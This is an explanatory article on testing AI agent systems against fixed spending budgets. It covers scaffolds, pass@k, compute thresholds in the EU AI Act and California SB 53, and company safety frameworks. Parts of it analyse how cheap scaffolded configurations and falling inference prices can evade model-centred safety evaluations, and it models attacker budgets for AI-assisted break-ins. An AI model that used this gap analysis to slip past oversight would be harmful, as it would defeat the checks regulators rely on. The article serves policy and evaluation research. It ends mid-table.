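# Testing AI agent systems against a fixed budget

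## What an agent system is and what it means to test it on a budget

An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop, so that the model can act on a computer as well as answer questions. Agents repair software, book flights, search databases and look for security holes. An agent's performance depends on the model, the surrounding program, the tools it can use and the budget its operator sets. A budgeted test measures the combined effect of all four. The evaluator sets a limit in money, time or computation, runs the agent on a collection of tasks, and counts how many it completes within the limit.

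Most published scores identify the model and little else. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), objects that a single number hides a design choice about how much computation the agent may use before it has to stop.

### One agent at work

A language model takes in text and produces more text. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having no memory between calls and no ability to act on its own. It reads and writes in tokens, chunks of text about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. Providers usually charge by the token, so tokens are a natural unit for an agent's spending, but the amount of text in a token varies. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, used about 30% fewer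 tokens for the same code once it had single tokens for runs of blank space.

The scaffold, which many engineers call the "harness", is the program that prompts the model, carries out the actions it requests and feeds back the results. One of the smallest is mini-swe-agent. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines its parts alongside those of ten other scaffolds. Its roughly 100 lines of code contain a loop, a prompt template, a list of messages, a cost limit, a step limit and one tool. A tool is any operation that the scaffold can perform for the model. This one runs typed commands on the computer, which is enough to read files, change them and start programs.

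Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of a website that lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. The steps below are an illustration of how an agent might fix this fault. The scaffold first sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, the bug report and a note that the model may run commands. The model replies with a line of reasoning and a command that searches the code for the word "password". The scaffold runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, adds the output to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back. The output lists several files, and the model's next command opens the one that looks most likely to contain the fault. The model rewrites the faulty condition and runs the project's tests, which show that the change broke something else. It fixes that too and signals that it has finished,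 and the scaffold collects the changed code.

Each round of action and result is a step. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) ran dozens of models through mini-swe-agent and allowed 250 steps per task.

The model retains nothing between calls, so every step resends the entire conversation. If the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 500, the record after twenty steps is 12,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 135,000 input tokens in total. Token budgets therefore look very large compared with the length of the work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count input, output and reasoning tokens (the text a model generates before its answer) and allow between 5 and 30 million per run in their main experiment.

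An agent's own report does not establish that it has succeeded. A booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but Anthropic recommends checking the airline's database for the reservation. A check of this kind is called a verifier. For the login fault, it could be a pair of automatic tests confirming that the site rejects both an empty password and a missing one. Verifiers have faults too. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, found that a task could tell the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look in one particular place. When an agent scores zero over many attempts, Anthropic's engineers suspect the task before the agent.

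### One model, several systems

An agent system is a model plus its scaffold, tools and inference budget, which is the most it may spend while working on a task. A configuration is one specific combination of these. The four configurations in this table are invented. They share the same small model, and every attempt uses its full inference budget.

| Configuration | Scaffold | Attempts per task | Spending limit per task | Tasks solved |
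|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plain | 1 | 10 cents | 20% |
| B | Plain | 1 | 40 cents | 30% |
| C | Supplies guidance on the task | 1 | 10 cents | 35% |
| D | Plain | 4 | 40 cents | 59% |

B spends four times as much as A on one longer attempt. C keeps A's limit, but its scaffold includes guidance on where to look. D makes four separate ten-cent attempts and submits whichever one the verifier accepts. Reporting that "the model scores 20%" would be accurate only for A.

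Real experiments support this, though less neatly. Wiedmann and colleagues varied what they told the agent about the task, how it reasoned, how firmly they asked it to check its work, whether it had 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and which of three sizes of model it ran on. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on each of four tasks from astrophysics and genomics. On the three tasks where they could rank the effects, information about the task had the largest effect, ahead of model size, and better-informed agents also cost less to run. Extra time raised the largest model's scores. With the two smaller models, more runs finished but the average score fell, perhaps because agents without a good idea continued with a bad one until they had something to submit. The ranking did not hold in every experiment. When the same researchers repeated theirs with Claude Sonnet 5, time mattered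 most.

They also found that telling an agent to verify its answer hardly changed its behaviour, but giving it a tool that scored its current answer against the reference solution did. Both models they gave this tool scored higher on every task, at a higher cost.

A bigger scaffold is not necessarily better. Barbaste and colleagues note that mini-swe-agent's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, are in the same range as those of scaffolds a thousand times its size, although the scores were obtained with different models and at different dates.

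The effect on rankings is easier to measure. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 31,000 runs from 22 benchmarks using a coefficient that approaches 1 when a ranking would hold under different test conditions. The coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone, depending on the benchmark. Even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the coefficient for models alone by no more than about 0.10, so adding tasks cannot make up for leaving scaffolds untested.

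*AstroAgentBench* (2026), a test of space-mission planning, treats two systems with the same model as distinct if their scaffold, tools, memory or feedback differ, and it gives each system two hours on the same hardware. According to *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026), a score for a whole system doesn't isolate what the model contributed.

### What another attempt is worth

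The 59% for configuration D comes from a standard measure. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.2 and k = 4, this gives 1 − 0.8^4 = 1 − 0.41 = 0.59.

Nobody knows p in advance, of course. Chen and colleagues, who took the measure over from work by Kulal and colleagues in 2019, run n attempts at a task, count the c that succeed, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts would contain at least one success:

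pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Two successes in ten attempts give, for k = 4, a result of 1 − 70/210, or 0.67. The tempting shortcut is to put the observed 20% into the first formula, which yields 0.59, but that estimate comes out too low on average. The number of attempts must also be at least k: a proof in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) rules out any unbiased estimate from fewer.

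Configuration D overstates the benefit of repeated attempts because it assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had the same 28.8% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts would have solved 97% of them. But Codex solved some problems on almost every attempt and others hardly ever. Chen and colleagues give three examples where the chance of success per attempt was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At 0.005, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is only about 39%.

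The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states explicitly. Attempts are not independent when an agent learns that its last answer was wrong and tries again, which is often more effective than trying again without that feedback. McFadyen and colleagues let agents resubmit up to 999 times within one run, so they measured the success of the whole run directly and ran each task five separate times.

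Someone also has to pick out the attempt that worked. When a refined version of Codex made a hundred attempts at each problem, unit tests (small automatic checks on a piece of code) identified a correct program for 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the program to which the model gave the highest average probability solved 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% from a single attempt. Much of the value of the hundred attempts therefore came from the verifier, in this case the unit tests. An intruder trying to get into a computer often has a verifier already, because the login either works or doesn't, and may need only one success. A company that uses agents to serve customers wants every attempt to work, but an agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets through three tasks in a row only about 42% of the time.

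### Holding the money fixed, or the success

With a budgeted test, an evaluator can measure the success rate at a fixed cost or the cost of reaching a fixed success rate. In an equal-cost comparison at 40 cents per task, the table shows that B solves 30% of tasks and D solves 59%. Four attempts with C's scaffold would solve 82%, on the same assumptions as before. To solve at least 80%, the plain scaffold needs eight ten-cent attempts and C's scaffold needs four, so the guidance halves the cost.

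Both measures have previously been used to benchmark optimisation algorithms, which search for the best solution to a problem, such as the shortest route through a list of cities. These algorithms improve their answers as they run, and a plot of quality against effort shows their progress. In *COCO*, which describes a platform for such tests, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) picture the fixed-cost measure as a vertical line through this plot and the fixed-target measure as a horizontal one. They prefer the fixed-target measure, arguing that "ten times faster" means the same thing to everyone, whereas halving the value an algorithm is trying to minimise may be trivial or extremely hard, depending on the problem. The survey *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) finds merit in both. A fixed-cost result always exists because every real computation has a limited budget, but some runs never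 reach a fixed target, and the evaluator must decide how to count them.

The case for testing at a fixed budget is a little stronger for agents, because the share of tasks solved is easier to interpret than the raw value of a mathematical function, and some tasks are so far beyond a system that it would fail them at any budget. But the system that does best at one budget can still do worse than others at another. Among optimisation algorithms, those that build an approximation of the problem that is quick to compute tend to do best on small budgets, and other kinds overtake them as the budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues found something similar with agents: newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably. They recommend reporting results across the whole range of budgets, because results at large budgets help show what a well-funded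 group could do, and results at small budgets help show who else could do it.

A test of the model alone is most likely to mislead when the configuration is cheap. Many safety policies and some laws attach duties to a model once it crosses a capability threshold (a level of measured ability) or a training-compute threshold (an amount of computation used to train it). The small model in the table might fall below both. It would fail four times out of five in configuration A, but succeed four times out of five with a better scaffold and 40 cents a task. If the tasks were break-ins, the second result would be the one that mattered. Most of the evidence on whether such gaps occur in practice comes from computer security, and other fields may differ. The question is whether a cheap configuration can be dangerous even if it passes every test centred on models.

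## How rules and company policies can miss a cheap agent system

Nobody can test every model closely, so legislators and AI companies must choose which ones to examine. Laws mostly use the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can estimate before the model exists, while companies mostly rely on tests of what the finished model can do. Both methods assess the model, but an agent system can change a good deal while its model stays the same.

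### Thresholds on training compute

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens in the training text. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) uses this approximation. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

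That would put it just above the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra obligations. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The threshold is in force, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of existing rules and of possible controls on how people use models.

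California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The Argentine newspaper La Nación, in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, reports that the count includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of material) and later modifications, and that developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. According to a second La Nación article, *Respaldada por Anthropic*, developers must publish a safety framework every year, issue a public report before they launch or modify a frontier model, and notify the state of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent.

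Other American rules are changing. A federal executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it. New York and Illinois have enacted their own frontier laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would replace the state laws and base obligations on what a system can do, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill had not had a hearing by mid-September.

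Ansari found that the EU Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code attach no duty to inference. SB 53, which Ansari did not include in the comparison, also bases its threshold on training.

Counting inference as well would hardly help. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. An agent run of 30 million tokens, the most that McFadyen and colleagues allowed in their main experiment, would take the model described above about 6 × 10^18 operations, or one two-millionth of its training compute. That would barely change the total, even if those tokens made the difference between a failed break-in and a successful one.

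### Thresholds on measured ability

A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how company frameworks generally work. The developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. It also states when it will test for them and how the results affect decisions about development and release. In one kind of test, novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and evaluators measure how much access to the model raises their success rate.

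The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, computer security and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. It requires testing of every new frontier model, of agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier, and of existing models when the conditions of their use change significantly. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also revised in 2025, sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to trigger an alert before a model reaches one of those levels.

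The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had risen fourfold since the last assessed model, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Elicitation is evaluators' effort to get a model to show its full ability. The policy was fairly demanding about this. Evaluators were to test a version of the model without safety training and consider what a realistic attacker could add, including a scaffold, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Google DeepMind likewise aimed to give its models suitable scaffolds.

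So these companies had noticed that a model can do more inside a good scaffold than on its own, but their policies largely let evaluators decide how many scaffolds to try and how much to spend on each.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development if models outpaced the company's ability to keep them safe. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, says the company replaced that commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains nothing binding on models the company uses only internally.

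### When the model is below the line

In October 2025, when SB 53 was new, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded its threshold of 10^26 operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. Carnegie also warned that better algorithms could allow more capable models to stay below the threshold.

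In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. A company that has crossed California's threshold of 10^26 operations once remains a covered developer, but it must publish a report before launch only for frontier models, which the statute defines by compute.

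Kaplan was replying to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to pace AI development by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. His comparison, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, shows that capability can rise while pretraining loss barely changes. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Training compute includes the later stages, but it is also only a proxy, because better methods can increase capability without more compute.

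Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to bring more Claude models under the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objects that it would burden smaller developers and favor richer ones. EconoTimes's *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that the proposed threshold is about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models. Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, suggests that the gap is much smaller than that, at least for Anthropic's models.

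Wherever the line stands, spending on inference can lift a model past others that trained with more compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, starts from earlier studies in which ten times as much inference improved performance about as much as three to ten times as much training. From these he takes a rule of thumb, counting in powers of ten:

effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra inference.

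Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference. Each extra power of ten in inference counts as 0.7 powers of ten in training, so the four extra powers count as 2.8. The model therefore performs as if its training had used 10^26.8 operations, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The 0.7 figure affects the result more than the rounding does. With the lowest figure in the range from those studies, the same model would only just reach 10^26, and with the highest it would reach 10^28.

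A factor of 10,000 also turns a ten-cent task into a $1,000 task, which is hardly cheap. A factor of 100 is more relevant here. It raises the price from ten cents to $10 and, by Ord's rule, improves performance about as much as using 25 times as much training. A model just under the EU's threshold would then perform like one well over California's. Ord adds that the benefit is greatest where a solution is easy to check, as in some mathematics and programming. Many break-ins are also easy to check.

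Ord considers counting inference towards the threshold but sees a problem in principle. Current rules single out dangerous objects, whereas a combined threshold would depend on how someone was using the object. One compromise would be a second, lower threshold for models trained to make use of long inference, but he concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

Some gains need no extra inference. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected published results on techniques that developers apply after the initial training, and converted each one into a "compute-equivalent gain". They estimated how much training compute a model would need to match its score with the technique without using it, then divided that by the training compute the model had actually used. Most of the techniques had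 a gain above 5, and some above 20. Four of their estimates follow.

| Technique | Tasks | Equivalent increase in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Facts, mathematics, dates | More than 20 times | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting to reason step by step | Various | More than 9 times | None | 10 times |
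| LATS, an agent scaffold | Short programming problems | More than 10 times | None | About 80 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | More than 26 times | About 0.05% | 200 times |

For the three techniques that increase the compute needed for each use, Ord's rule would predict gains of about 5, 21 and 41. Most of the figures in the table are lower bounds, so the two approaches are at least compatible. The tool-using model is harder for a regulator to deal with. It had 6.7 billion parameters and beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and it needed no more compute to run than before. California's count includes fine-tuning, but an extra 0.1% will almost never put a model over the threshold, and a new scaffold adds nothing to the count.

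These figures are from 2023. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. A technique that helps with arithmetic may do nothing for other tasks, and none of the four rows concerns computer security. Newer models also have tool use and step-by-step reasoning built in, so they can't gain the same advantage again. The point about who can make such improvements has held up better. The researchers put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million. Fine-tuning for their cheapest techniques costs one ten-thousandth of that, or $5,000.

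Developers can also keep a model below a threshold on purpose, and Ansari cites research on how they might do so.

### When one test stands for every system

Suppose a developer does test its model for dangerous abilities, and its policy calls for safeguards once the model solves half of a set of break-in tasks. The small model in the previous section's invented table would solve fewer than half with one ten-cent attempt per task, but at least half with four. Whether the developer adds safeguards therefore depends on how many attempts its evaluators allow.

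A serious elicitation effort would try more than one configuration, and the company policies encourage that. But evaluators work to a deadline, often with a scaffold their own company built, while customers and other outsiders later build many others. For this reason, Ansari distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the company that deploys it, the user, and the person who fine-tunes it or builds a scaffold around it. A developer's test before release can only sample what the others might do. Model rankings were unstable in Hardy and colleagues' analysis, which suggests that the choice of sample matters, though those benchmarks measured ordinary skills rather than dangerous ones.

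Outsiders often can't tell how wide the sample was. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on the automation of research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The report rests substantially on non-public evidence, including internal evaluation suites, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, but readers of the public version have to take the budget and the scaffolds largely on trust. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, an independent commentary on one release from that period, Anthropic was right to release the model under its third safety level, but the process behind the decision was breaking down.

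California may broaden the range of tests. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations that include state standards and independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. These recommendations are not law, and the legislature returns on 7 December, as Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The governor's summary doesn't specify how much testers should spend or which scaffolds they should use, and independent testers who ran only one configuration would repeat the developers' mistake. The EU's Code of Practice, which accompanies the AI Act, already includes requirements for how developers test.

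### When a cleared model gets cheaper or better equipped

The result of a fixed-budget test can become wrong within a year because inference prices fall. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a unit of inference fell by 90% over 18 months. Suppose a newly released model needs $40 worth of inference to break into a target. It would be no use to an intruder who will spend no more than $5 on each one. If prices fell at the same rate again, the same run would cost $4 eighteen months later, with no change to the model, the scaffold or the number of tokens.

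Ord regards the high cost of inference as a partial protection. An open-weight model that needs vast amounts of computation from its users is less attractive to them, and less dangerous, than one whose developer has already paid for the ability in training. This protection weakens as inference gets cheaper.

Scaffolds also improve, and usually someone other than the model's developer improves them. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer modifies a frontier model, but an outsider's new scaffold doesn't change the model, so it seems unlikely to trigger that requirement. The OpenAI framework's provision for significant changes in the conditions of use is closer to covering this case, but the company has to learn of the change first. If the model is open-weight, the company may never learn of the change, and it can't recall the copies.

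The obvious response is to place some duties on the use of models. Ansari's survey covers twenty ways of doing this, some for monitoring use, some for verifying what is running and some for enforcing limits, and rates how ready each one is. For fifteen of them a major provider already has the underlying technology in production. That sounds more comfortable than it is, because the rating describes the technology and does not promise that a determined opponent can't get round it. Ansari found that the mechanisms hold up against ordinary users when the company running the model cooperates. None was adequate against a state that runs its own. People who fine-tune a model can strip out the controls inside it, and models on private computers escape much of what a cloud provider can see. (The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly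 on five.)

Davidson and colleagues proposed a simpler approach, a "safety buffer", in which protective measures would begin at a level of ability somewhat below the dangerous one, to leave room for later improvements. It is hard to decide how wide the buffer should be, because a developer that has measured its model at one budget has little basis for guessing what the model will do at ten times that budget. After a 90% fall in price, the original budget will buy roughly as much as ten times that budget did before.

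### What can be said for the thresholds

Defenders of compute thresholds don't usually claim that the thresholds catch everything. A threshold spares the great majority of developers from rules written for a few, and it uses a number that a developer knows early and an auditor can check. Ansari accepts it as a useful pre-screen. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to report each year, starting in 2027, on whether the law's definitions need updating. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a later Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, treats the question of which companies to cover as still open.

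There is also a technical defence, which is that if a model has no chance of solving a task, a thousand attempts are no better than one. Ord acknowledges that many methods of using more inference reach a plateau where more computation stops helping, and that someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues similarly say that the output of early language models was so weak that developers gained more from improving the model than from collecting more attempts. Many of the techniques in the 2023 survey also worked only once a model was large enough. But the point at which more computation stops helping can change, and Ord's own counter-example is o3, which made good use of 10,000 times as much computation as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

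The remaining argument is that the most capable models usually acquire an ability first, so a dangerous skill should show up in a heavily tested model before it reaches a cheap one. But the interval is short. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models, about six or seven months behind.

These arguments largely answer the worry about models below the compute line, provided the line is in the right place. A weak model whose performance plateaus is harmless at any budget, and a stronger one provides some warning. Kaplan's disclosure weakens this defence more in California than in Europe, because California's threshold of 10^26 operations can't be relied on to catch the frontier models that are supposed to provide that warning.

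The defence is much weaker for a model that its developer tested in only one configuration. Testing a frontier model gives early warning only if the evaluators spend enough, and use a good enough scaffold, to see the ability when it first appears. They also can't assume from one measurement that the success rate has reached a plateau, because finding a plateau requires raising the budget until the success rate stops rising.

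Frontier models reach a capability first, which gives regulators a rough idea of what to look for, and when, in an older model that passed its tests and then became cheaper to run. But someone still has to retest the older model with the new scaffold and at the new prices, and a training-compute threshold gives no one a reason to do that.

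## Setting the budget and counting what is spent

Many tests stop an agent after a fixed number of steps, whatever those steps cost. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, argues in its essay *When Success Rates Mislead* that results under such a limit reflect an arbitrary cutoff as well as the model's ability. A spending limit is easier to justify, because an evaluator can tie it to what a particular kind of attacker could spend.

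### Whose money it is

Irregular is mainly concerned with attackers outside government who go after many systems at once, try again when they fail and expect little punishment. These attackers can afford an operation that costs $100 or even $1,000. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity. An operation at the fifth and highest level is roughly comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years with a state's infrastructure and up to $1 billion to spend. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five levels.

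RAND's billion has to pay for people and equipment as well as any AI. To turn a sum like that into a limit for one task, an evaluator must decide how much would go to inference and how many targets that amount would be split across. The three attackers in this table are invented.

| Attacker | Money for inference | Targets | Budget per target | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | $1,000 | 10 | $100 | The tokens |
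| Criminal group | $500,000 | 1,000 | $500 | The tokens, sometimes a server or an account |
| State agency | $10 million | 1 | $10 million | Possibly the whole operation |

The criminal group has 500 times as much money as the individual but only five times as much per target. It also works for profit, so it will stop when break-ins cost more than they bring in, which may happen well before the money runs out. The state agency has alternatives, such as recruiting an insider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts about the theft of AI research secrets, and the experts rated such human methods as highly feasible at every level of capacity. An agency has little reason to pay more for an AI agent than the same result would cost by other means.

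The low end of the budget range deserves the most care in a test meant to find cheap dangerous systems, because far more people have $100 than $10 million. But a test that stops at $100 can't distinguish a task the system will never solve from one it would solve for $200. Testing at the high end shows what the system can do with more money and gives some warning of what may become cheap later.

No evaluator will run a whole benchmark at $10 million a task. Even at $1,000 per run, 50 tasks with five runs each would cost $250,000. Irregular suggests spending on tests in proportion to the damage that misuse could do. An evaluator could do this by keeping the largest budgets for the few tasks where misuse would do the most harm. Irregular also recommends a buffer, because attackers may have a better scaffold than the evaluator or be better at elicitation. A test can also underestimate the cost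 to an attacker, since someone who can't reproduce the evaluator's scaffold will pay more for the same result.

### When more money does not help

Irregular's own exception is a skilled group, often working for a state, that wants to enter one particular live system. A failed attempt there can have political consequences, put the defenders on alert or permanently close the way in. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure leads to detection with probability q, after which the attacker has to give up. The chance of ever getting in is then

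p / (p + (1 − p)q).

With p at 5% and q at 20%, this comes to 21%, however rich the attacker is. Raising p to 10% would increase it to 36%, but making each attempt cheaper would not change it. For this attacker, the success rate over the first few attempts matters more than the cost. If q were zero, as it nearly is for someone probing thousands of poorly monitored systems, the attacker would eventually get in, and cost would be the main obstacle.

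Access can also be a barrier. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, but security teams have to apply for the advanced hacking abilities of its sister model, Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, on a series of hacking challenges. It refused all 117 attempts, so a bigger budget would only have produced more refusals. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, refused none.

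### Tokens, dollars, processor-hours or minutes

Token counts are a good unit for records because they stay the same when a provider changes its prices. They work less well as a limit because token prices vary so much. In Anthropic's *Pricing*, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for the current models, and a token costs 80 times as much on Claude Fable 5.2 as on Claude Haiku 5.5 with short prompts. Anthropic also notes that Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards may need up to 35% more tokens for the same text, so a limit of a million tokens may be tighter for a new model than for an old one. Rankings by tokens and by dollars can therefore differ.

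A budget in dollars measures what an attacker would have to spend, and it lets an evaluator add up tokens, searches and rented servers. Its weakness is that sellers set the prices and can change them overnight or even by the hour. According to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, the company charges twice as much during seven peak hours each weekday as at other times. An evaluator who ran a test of its models during peak hours and repeated it later that day might record half the cost.

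Processor-hours are a suitable unit for people who run open-weight models on their own machines, and for testing agents whose work includes training models. The count is hard to interpret without knowing the type of chip and how busy it was, because an idle processor costs as much to rent as a working one. Customers of a closed model usually can't see how many processor-hours they used.

Elapsed time matters when a defender might notice an intruder or repair the fault. It is a poor guide to cost, since an operator can run a hundred agents side by side or pay for speed. Anthropic's fast mode produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. OpenAI charges three times its standard rate for its Ultrafast service, and will charge six times the standard rate from March 2027. For operators who can wait, Anthropic gives a 50% discount on requests that it may process in batches, although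 each step an agent takes would then have to wait its turn.

Kassianik and colleagues set their limits in dollars, which seems the best choice when the limit represents an attacker's resources. The other units still belong in the records.

### What belongs in the account

Most of an agent's input repeats earlier parts of the conversation, so providers offer caching, in which they store the results of processing the earlier text and charge less to reuse them. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store new text for five minutes, and between a fortieth and a tenth of the input price each time it is reused. Calculating the total cost therefore requires separate counts of new input, stored input, reused input and output, with any reasoning tokens included in the output.

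The discount can disappear during a run. If an agent waits six minutes for a program to finish, the five-minute cache expires, and everything must be processed and paid for again at the next step. Switching hosts mid-run can have the same effect, so Kassianik and colleagues sent the calls for each open-weight model to one main host and kept two others in reserve.

The total includes failed runs, even those the evaluator cut off at the limit. Failed runs tend to cost more because a successful agent stops when it reaches its goal, so averaging only the successes would badly understate the cost. In one of Irregular's challenges, the average successful run cost $7.15, while the average across all runs was $40.18.

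Tools can cost more than the model. Kassianik and colleagues tested agents on defensive work, investigating past attacks, and priced a web search at half a cent and a website's ownership history at $1.29. Each agent could buy up to three histories per question, for a total of $3.87, while the limit on model spending was $2.10 for most models. The researchers stored the answers to avoid paying twice, but still charged each agent the full price because a new user would have to pay it. Their totals leave out servers, storage and human analysts' time. Leaving out analysts' time matters more for a company considering a defensive agent than for an intruder, because an intruder's successes are usually obvious.

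An agent that does AI research also runs experiments, as in METR's study using NanoGPT, a small language model. The processor time for those experiments is part of the cost.

Hosts charge different prices for the same open-weight model. Kassianik and colleagues averaged the prices of three hosts, whereas Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used the cheapest host they could find. The cheapest host is the better choice for a test of dangerous abilities, because an attacker can look for the lowest price too. An attacker who doesn't want a host to see the work has to rent or buy hardware, and then the cost per token depends on how busy the hardware is. A server that rents for $20 an hour and processes 10 million tokens in that time costs $2 per million tokens. If it is busy for only one hour in ten, the cost is $20 per million. Falling token prices don't show that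 this cost is falling. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the rental price of AI processors rose in 2026 while token prices fell.

Building a scaffold or fine-tuning a model costs money once. If development costs D and inference costs c per target, the total cost per target across N targets is D/N + c. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuning compute for their cheapest techniques would cost $5,000. This would add $5 per target for the criminal group in the table and $500 per target for the lone individual, who has $100. But if someone else publishes the fine-tuned model, the individual pays nothing for it, so an evaluator should report development costs separately and say whether the result is public.

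### One run at several prices

The following example uses real prices but an invented run. The first prompt has 5,000 tokens, and each of the 100 steps adds 300 tokens written by the model and 700 returned by tools. In total, the model processes 5.45 million input tokens, but only 104,000 of them are new rather than repeated from earlier steps. The agent also makes 20 web searches and uses a hosted workspace for an hour.

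| Item | Amount | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Fable 5.2, no caching | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 104,000 tokens | $1.04 | $0.83 | $1.04 |
| Repeated input | 5,346,000 tokens | $1.07 | $42.77 | $2.14 |
| Output | 30,000 tokens | $1.20 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Web searches | 20 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
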